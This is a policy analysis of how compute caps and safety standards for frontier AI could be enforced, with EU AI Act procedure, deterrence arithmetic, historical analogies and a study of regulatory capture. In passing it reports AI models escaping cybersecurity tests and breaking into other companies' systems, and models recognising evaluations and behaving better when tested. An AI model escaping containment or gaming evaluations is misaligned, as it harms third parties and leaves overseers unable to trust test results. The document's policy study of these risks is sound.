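Proving and penalising a violation takes time. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law governing online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect for large platforms in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

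The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading "verified" badges, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It had not yet decided the part of the case about illegal content, where it has to judge whether X did enough to reduce a risk. This is one case from another field, but the Commission did decide on the more checkable duties first. That decision took two years from the opening of the case, and a frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

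### How large a penalty has to be

Economists since Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* appeared in 1968, have treated deterrence as a matter of expected cost. A company that cares only about money will comply if:

chance of detection × chance of proof × penalty > gain from the violation

The figures below are illustrative, based on the assumptions that the company would gain €1 billion by breaking the law and that a regulator finds and proves violations of a cap more easily than violations of a standard.

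| | Chance of detection | Chance of proof | Penalty needed | Largest gain that a €1.5 billion fine would outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 0.8 | 0.9 | €1.4 billion | €1.1 billion |
| Safety standard | 0.5 | 0.3 | €6.7 billion | €225 million |

The last column uses the largest fine that the EU could impose on a developer with a yearly turnover of €50 billion. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, the maximum is €1.5 billion, which would just be enough to deter a violation of the cap but is less than a quarter of the €6.7 billion needed to deter a violation of the standard. The maximum fine would reach €6.7 billion only for a developer with a turnover of about €222 billion.

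Fines may be well below the ceiling. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the company made under a code of practice. It must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that slightly exceeded a cap could therefore argue that its estimate was honest, so even a numerical rule can lead to a dispute over whether the developer took enough care.

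The ceiling on fines is weakest against young companies. Any developer with a turnover below €500 million faces a fine of at most €15 million, even if investors have given it billions to spend on chips. American state penalties are lower still. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. At the chances assumed for a standard, the expected fine would outweigh a gain of only $150,000.

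Mistaken findings weaken deterrence further. Suppose an honest developer has a 5% chance of being wrongly penalised under the standard, while a violator has the 15% chance implied by the table. Obeying the law then lowers the chance of a penalty by only 10 percentage points, and the penalty needed rises to €10 billion. Some honest companies would also receive this fine, which might make legislators and judges reluctant to impose it.

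A ban on sales can cost a developer more than a fine. The developer in the example earns about €4.2 billion a month, so a two-week ban on all its sales would cost it more than the maximum fine, though a ban on one new model would leave its older ones on sale. The power to stop a release or a training run also matters because the formula only works if someone can collect the penalty afterwards. A company that expected to gain a decisive lead in AI might accept any fine, and no fine would repair a catastrophe.

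### European enforcement since August 2026

The EU gained its power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require changes. In the most serious cases, it can have a model withdrawn from the market. Christoph describes these powers as escalating steps. If a company offers commitments during talks with the Office, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

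The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Several of its provisions bear directly on the chances of detection and proof:

- Examiners can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the machines it runs on, and any access that the company gives its own employees.
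- The Commission can make the company switch off logs that would show what the examiners did. This makes it harder for a company to learn the tests, though the model itself might still recognise them.
- In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence suggests a violation at first sight.
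- The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the evidence in the file.
- The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years plus any time that court cases take.

The EU's Court of Justice can review any fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

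Interim measures partly make up for the difficulty of proving that a company failed a standard, because the Commission can act on weaker evidence while the danger is current. Fines for misleading the Commission, which have the same 3% ceiling as fines for breaking safety duties, also help. Officials who caught a developer understating its compute could fine it without showing that its model was dangerous. They would still need to establish the true figure, and according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the Act's measure, cumulative compute, is hard to define.

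The AI Office began enforcement with formal requests for information, which it first sent to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, had found supervision very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from companies that build on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

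The first serious test came from the summer's hacking incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. The AI Office asked both companies for more information in October, and the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

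It isn't clear that the companies broke the Act. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting its reach. The Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and a model that escapes during testing may not be on sale anywhere. A compute cap would avoid this dispute because it applies to training, whether or not the developer ever sells the model, but these models could have stayed under any cap and still hacked their victims.

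The Commission also didn't have to detect the incidents, because the companies disclosed them. Large fines for disclosed incidents would strengthen deterrence only if the regulator could find the undisclosed ones. Otherwise, a company might conclude that it was cheaper not to disclose. The AI Office has few people to look for undisclosed incidents. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

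### The 150-kiloton limit

The table above uses a 90% chance of proving a violation of the cap. Two older cases show how that assumption can fail even when the law contains a precise number.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Each country estimated the other's yields from the strength of the seismic waves recorded at distant stations.

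The strength of the waves also depends on the rock. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, had harder and more stable rock than the American site in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size there produced a stronger signal at distant stations. Seismic magnitude rises by only about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, so a small error in magnitude causes a large error in yield. An uncorrected magnitude difference of 0.2 would make a lawful 150-kiloton test look like one of about 280 kilotons.

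Starting in 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit. Many seismologists disagreed because of the geology, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The treaty provided for the two countries to exchange data on their test sites, including the yields of past explosions, which would have let each side correct its estimates. But the exchange depended on ratification, and neither country ratified the treaty until 1990.

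The United States and the Soviet Union settled the dispute by measuring explosions on site. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The American method used a cable buried near the bomb. Scientists calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. A new protocol, signed in 1990, gave each side the right to take such measurements at the other's larger tests. The treaty entered into force that December, two months after the last Soviet test.

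Compute estimates have a similar weakness, except that the uncertainty comes from utilisation rather than geology. Suppose that a regulator's estimates fall within a factor of 2 of the truth 95% of the time, and that it acts only when its estimate is at least twice the cap, so that it can be confident of a violation. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely and large errors are rare, a run of 1.33 × 10^26 FLOP under a cap of 10^26 would trigger action only about one time in eight. The chance would reach 90% only for runs more than three times the cap.

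If the estimates were accurate to within 30%, the regulator's chance of proving the same violation would rise to 57%. Access to the chips' logs could raise it further, as access to the test sites did for the treaty.

One advantage of a cap is that the size of a violation can be expressed as a number. Lawmakers can tolerate small excesses, as the treaty did, and make the fine grow with the excess. They would find it much harder to write a sliding scale for how far a model's risk exceeded an acceptable level.

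### Volkswagen's test-recognising cars

The American limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was also a number, 0.07 grams per mile, and Volkswagen's cars met it in the laboratory. The company had installed software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

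Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, drove several diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board and found that two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit. After the results came out in May 2014, the company spent more than a year blaming technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In 2017, it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums to buy back cars and compensate owners.

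Once the researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road, the precise limit helped because 40 times the limit was indisputably a violation. The limit didn't help reveal the fraud while regulators relied on a test that the cars' software could detect. After a year of questions, the company confessed only when regulators threatened to withhold approval.

An owner of AI chips could try to evade a compute cap by running permitted work whenever inspectors were watching. Shavit's scheme guards against this by having chips record their contents at random moments. A safety standard that relies on testing models is more vulnerable to this kind of evasion, because some models already recognise tests and behave better in them.

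Engineers at Volkswagen wrote the software to deceive, and prosecutors could trace it to people and documents. But a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it to. To fine its developer under Article 101, the Commission would have to show at least negligence. It might be able to show this if the developer knew that the model often suspected it was being tested and relied on the good results anyway.

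### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project ranked four ways to slow frontier AI development in the United States, from the easiest to carry out to the hardest:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.
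2. Minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for published safety research.
3. A limit on how capable a model may be if a company uses it to automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, for example.
4. A maximum level of risk, which third-party assessors would enforce.

The group thinks a government should start with the simplest option and move down the list as it builds the capacity to run the harder ones, though the group would choose only one of the second and third. It sees the pause as a temporary measure until there are rules that allow training to resume. If catastrophic abilities seem far enough away, it might skip the pause. It believes the government could impose limits now with little setup, but that preparation would make them cheaper and more effective.

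The group considers the maximum risk level the ideal regime because the first three options are only proxies for risk. It comes last because it needs more preparation, could be hard to run competently and depends on subjective judgements. Kaplow's analysis supports a similar order for a different reason. Officials who have assessed many models know better what a standard should mean, though by his argument they might then write that knowledge into new rules.

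The ranking also roughly follows how hard a violation would be to prove. During a pause, one verified job that improves a model is enough to prove a violation, without an estimate of total compute. But an auditor would still need to recognise such a job among ordinary customer requests, which is difficult when reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference. For the third option, an auditor would compare two dates. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that it would be hard to say when training ends, which is a real problem for companies that keep updating a model after release. The auditor would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

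Other commenters disputed whether a simple rule would be quick. One argued that no existing American statute clearly authorises limits on compute, that an agency usually needs 12 to 24 months to write a rule, and that a single judge could then suspend it. Including time for Congress to pass a law first, this commenter expected four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. These are anonymous opinions, but the first suggests that a pause could be easy to check and still take years to become law, which the ranking doesn't take into account.

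METR's deep access at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it as soon as an audit threatened to constrain its training. A violation would then be harder to detect and prove just when the company had the most to gain from it. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and the EU's new procedure gives the Commission a comparable power to demand employee-level access to a model. An American regulator would need the same power to enforce any of the four options against a company that had stopped cooperating.

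## Regulatory capture under compute caps and under safety standards

Regulatory capture happens when regulation shifts toward the interests of the regulated companies and away from the public's. It can happen even when the regulator has a legal right to enter those companies. It doesn't require bribes, and the officials involved may not notice it.

### How companies capture a regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities and had not approved a new major airline since 1938.

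Stigler's explanation is that an industry has much more at stake in a rule than any one member of the public. Suppose a weak safety rule is worth $1 billion to one AI company and costs each of 330 million Americans $3. The public loses about as much as the company gains, but the company would be willing to spend $50 million on lobbyists, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $3.

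Companies also gain influence because regulators depend on them for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, the industry knows far more than its regulator and a few companies hold most of the resources, as in AI. Officials who recognise that they don't understand the technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the answer.

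The movement of staff between regulator and industry is a third route to capture. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company has a reason not to offend it, and one who has just left such a company may still see its problems as an insider would. Even officials who don't expect an industry job may come to share the industry's outlook because they have similar training and go to the same events. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture, and used it to help explain why American financial regulators were so trusting before the crash of 2008.

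### The 2024 interviews

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

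| Route | Interviews that called it important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
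| Influence over the media | 7 |

Wei and colleagues say capture requires both an outcome that harms the public interest and industry influence that caused it. Under this definition, successful lobbying for a good rule is not capture. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none, the opposite of the outcome in Stigler's airline example. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers made no difference when a training run costs a billion dollars.

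Wei and colleagues counted opinions from a small, non-random sample. The opinions also predate the enforcement of any law on general-purpose AI, so the experts could describe how companies influence the writing of rules but not how they influence inspectors. The more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses the word "capture" less cautiously and sets out to map "industry interference and government complicity".

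### Why a safety standard gives companies more openings

Each of the five steps in testing a model against a safety standard takes judgement. If six companies each released four models a year, the regulator would make 120 such judgements. A company could gain a little from each, and few outsiders would hear about it. Legislators who set a compute cap make one large decision for all companies, usually in public.

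The company also has most of what an examiner needs to make those judgements, because its staff know the model best and it controls access to the model unless a law requires otherwise. Under the White House accord, it chooses and hires the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to resolve doubts in the company's favour.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds". The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more of. Every dispute over a safety standard is technical in this way. A dispute over a compute cap can be technical too, but the regulator can check chip-hours against electricity bills and cloud records that the developer did not produce.

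Nobody has yet enforced both compute caps and safety standards on AI developers for long enough to compare them. Banking regulators have applied both a judgement-based rule and a simple limit to the same banks. Aviation regulators have let a company's own employees judge its safety.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. Under the international Basel II rules, each loan was multiplied by a risk weight, and a bank needed capital worth 8% of the total. A bank with €100 million of loans therefore needed €8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100%, but only €2 million at 25%. From 2007, German banks could calculate many of these weights with their own models, once supervisors had approved them.

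*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, compares loans regulated under banks' own models with loans still under the old rules. The comparison was possible because banks moved their loans to the new system at different times. In an earlier working paper, the three economists found that the models had predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans under the models had lower risk weights than the others but defaulted more often. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and did not report it to the regulator. Under-reporting was greater at banks that stood to gain more from it.

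This is good evidence that companies will understate a risk when the estimate determines what a rule costs them, even when a regulator has approved the method. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the supervisors may have missed the error. The economists could measure the error only because thousands of borrowers eventually defaulted. If an AI developer understated the chance of a catastrophe, there might never be an event that exposed the error.

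The simple alternative is a leverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold capital equal to a fixed share of its total assets and other exposures, whatever their risk. Later international rules set the minimum at 3%, so a bank with €100 million of loans would need €3 million of capital even if its own model required only €2 million. But the ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a doubtful loan, which encourages banks to hold the doubtful loan. A compute cap has the same defect because it treats careful and reckless developers alike.

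Banks have found ways around the leverage ratio too. Some shrank their balance sheets for a few days at the end of each quarter, when regulators checked the ratio. In April 2020, the Federal Reserve let large American banks leave US Treasury bonds and deposits at the Fed out of the calculation for a year. The banks lobbied to keep the exemption, but the Fed let it lapse. The debate was public, and it concerned a single exemption simple enough for any newspaper to explain.

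### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying new planes. Boeing paid the people who did this for the 737 MAX. The plane's new MCAS software could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor, and faulty readings led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

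A congressional investigation found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained.

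Having numerical measurements did not prevent a failure of oversight at the FAA. Boeing had increased the distance that MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Those engineers could easily have compared the two figures if they had received them. A compute cap could fail in the same way if only the developer's employees saw the chip logs.

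The Boeing case is most relevant to embedded evaluators. METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees, an important difference from Boeing's representatives, but they depend on the company for access and have to keep working with the people responsible for any fault they report.

### Capturing the number itself

Legislators have to choose a cap's level, its exemptions and what counts toward it, and companies can influence each choice. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the compute thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and by widening an exemption for open-source models. Cédric O, a former French official who had co-founded the AI company Mistral, lobbied for an exemption.

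A weak compute cap is easy to overlook because inspectors can enforce it perfectly. If the cap is higher than the compute companies plan to use in any training run, they will pass every audit. The rules for what counts toward a cap can also weaken it. Leaving out discarded branches of a training run, as the developers' own Frontier Model Forum recommends, would raise the real limit without changing the stated one.

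Caps can also favour the companies that are already ahead. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP but allow continued use of existing models. A company that had trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP before the ban could keep selling it, while newcomers could train with only a fiftieth as much. A cap limiting research to 15% of a company's compute would let a company with a million H100s use 150,000 for research and a company with 100,000 use 15,000, preserving the larger company's tenfold lead. R Street, a free-market think tank, describes how incumbents use rules to raise their rivals' costs and win market share.

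In a December 2026 post, Amodei describes how much say large companies have when a bill takes shape. 凤凰网 published the post in Chinese translation as *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei recalls concluding that California's SB 1047 would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He worked on the bill for hours a day for several weeks and wrote much of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. He says SB 53's authors had to compromise until at least one large company besides Anthropic stopped opposing it.

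The laws that passed fit this account. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Codifying existing practice is useful because it stops companies from quietly dropping their safeguards, but it costs the leading companies little. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large companies like such laws because they avoid new expense and force competitors up to the same level.

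SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, yet passing it still took compromise. SB 1047 was stricter, and Amodei says all the large companies loathed it and the industry found even an amended version too strict. A cap that stopped companies from training bigger models would probably meet at least as much resistance, including heavy lobbying. Companies can also lobby over the text of a safety standard, and they get another chance to influence the outcome each time an examiner applies it. A cap is less exposed once it is set, but it loses some of this advantage if better algorithms force the regulator to reset it twice a year, because each review reopens the argument about its level. Even then, a single figure covers every developer, so it is hard to favour one company without the others noticing.

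### Officials who abuse their discretion

Officials as well as companies can misuse a vague rule. An official with the power to block any model that poses "unacceptable" risk could threaten to find a model unsafe unless its developer dropped a lawsuit or changed the model's answers about politics. A court would struggle to tell whether such a finding was honest. Under a compute cap, the official would need evidence that a training run exceeded the limit, and the developer could use its logs to dispute the claim. Officials could still abuse a cap by inspecting disfavoured companies more often, or by withholding approvals where a regime requires them.

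Anthropic has reason to take this risk seriously. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that the company was fighting in court the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a "supply chain risk". Amodei attributes some of the hostility from parts of the government to Anthropic's campaign for regulation.

Other industries may also want to capture the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, but that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who could press a central regulator to restrict AI for their own reasons. A regulator with wide discretion could impose the restrictions they want in the name of safety.

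Amodei makes a less obvious argument against broad powers. He says agencies that can block products at will often face no pressure to follow a rigorous process, so they may approve products more readily than agencies that have to justify their decisions in court. This is plausible, but he gives no examples, and having to win in court can also discourage an agency from acting at all. Anthropic raised that objection in its own draft bill.

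### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) observed that the government apparently could not block a model that threatened 49 deaths and $999 million in damage.

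Under Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court to block a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft barred every other agency or official from suspending one. Evaluators would have had 72 hours to notify Commerce of an imminent risk.

The bill was meant to turn the company's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 into legal language, but several safeguards against capture did not survive the translation:

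| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies as an evaluator | Government publishes standards and explores licensing | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who pays | Government, or a common pool, to keep evaluators independent of any one developer | The developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Who chooses | Government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random, mainly in high-stakes cases | The developer |
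| State laws | Congress overrides them only if federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Anthropic (2026) had itself warned in the framework of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. Critics found the same problem in the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

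Hashim also objected that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The bill gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it was under existing law.

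Another critic, 陈 (2026), pointed out in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* that no publicly known AI incident had been serious enough to meet the draft's test. 陈 also argued that the rules would cost companies already at the frontier the least and make it expensive for newcomers to enter the market. The second point is doubtful because the framework covers only developers that train with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A newcomer would therefore be exempt until it was already large.

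Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and said the company would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended court approval as a guard against abuse but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He said the death and damage figures came from California law and were probably due for review.

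Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the government to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He notes that officials in effect already did this to Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that he thinks did lasting damage to America's relations with its allies. In December, Amodei took responsibility for the draft's errors and admitted he had not read the text. He said Anthropic had never intended it as a complete bill or made it a major lobbying effort.

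Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the episode is attempted influence, not capture, because no legislature adopted the text. It does show how dependence on a company's knowledge works in practice. According to Cimino and Amodei, Anthropic wrote the language because congressional offices had asked what its ideas would look like as a bill. Some critics object to that arrangement whatever the bill contains. A coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate in a September letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), to let the government and "not AI companies" set binding safety standards.

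The draft also failed publicly within four days of the leak. Critics could compare its clauses with the FRONTIER Act and with Anthropic's earlier promises, which they could not have done if an examiner had privately agreed to an easier test.

### Expertise inside government

Wei and colleagues say governments and civil society urgently need to build up their own expertise. A regulator that can run its own tests doesn't have to accept the company's account of a model, and Anthropic's framework says government evaluators might eventually replace private ones. The AI Office's evaluation unit, with 36 staff, is a small start.

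Hiring experts creates its own problems. Many of the best candidates come from AI companies or could earn far more at one, and a strict ban on moving between government and industry would drive them away from government. Wei and colleagues suggest cooling-off rules, better-trained ethics offices, higher pay and more rewarding work. Expertise may also change what officials want. The former congressional staffer observed that offices with more technical staff are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The staff may have understood the problem better or absorbed the industry's outlook, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which. Many of the experts thought targeted measures could hardly fix cultural capture.

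Verifying a compute cap requires fewer experts of this kind. An inspector who checks serial numbers and reruns training segments needs skill but does not have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### Auditors whom the regulator assigns

The best evidence for changing who hires the auditor comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution and each plant chose its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the existing system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher.

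For a random half of the plants eligible for audits, the economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because a second team can't remeasure whether a safety case is convincing. It could recount the chip-hours behind a compute cap or rerun a jailbreak test, much as it can measure a chimney again and get nearly the same figure. But if two auditors disagreed about a safety case, the regulator would not know which had been too lenient.

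Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. If only three organisations were qualified to assess frontier models, a company would still get its preferred auditor a third of the time. Paying auditors from a common fund could help sooner, because it removes the developer's control over an auditor's income even when there are few auditors.

### Published data

Publishing data lets people outside the regulator notice when it has become too friendly with the companies it regulates. For a compute cap, the useful data are just the chip-hours, tokens, parameters and utilisation for each run. A university researcher could recalculate the total compute in an afternoon and ask why an inspector had accepted a doubtful figure.

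Anthropic's framework aims for readers of the public risk report to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen all the evidence. The heavy redactions in METR's assessment of the company's research speed show that this goal is far from met. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a biology test could help an attacker. But a captured regulator could misuse that justification, so auditors would need the right to disclose what kind of evidence was missing, as METR did.

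Behn, Haselmann and Vig could catch the German banks because the central bank's credit register recorded both the predicted risk of each loan and what happened to it. An AI regulator could collect similar data by having developers file numerical forecasts before each release, such as how many jailbreaks their filters would let through in six months or how many serious incidents they expected. Researchers could later compare the forecasts with the record. A company that was always too optimistic about small failures would have a harder time persuading an examiner to trust it about large ones, though the comparison would not measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.
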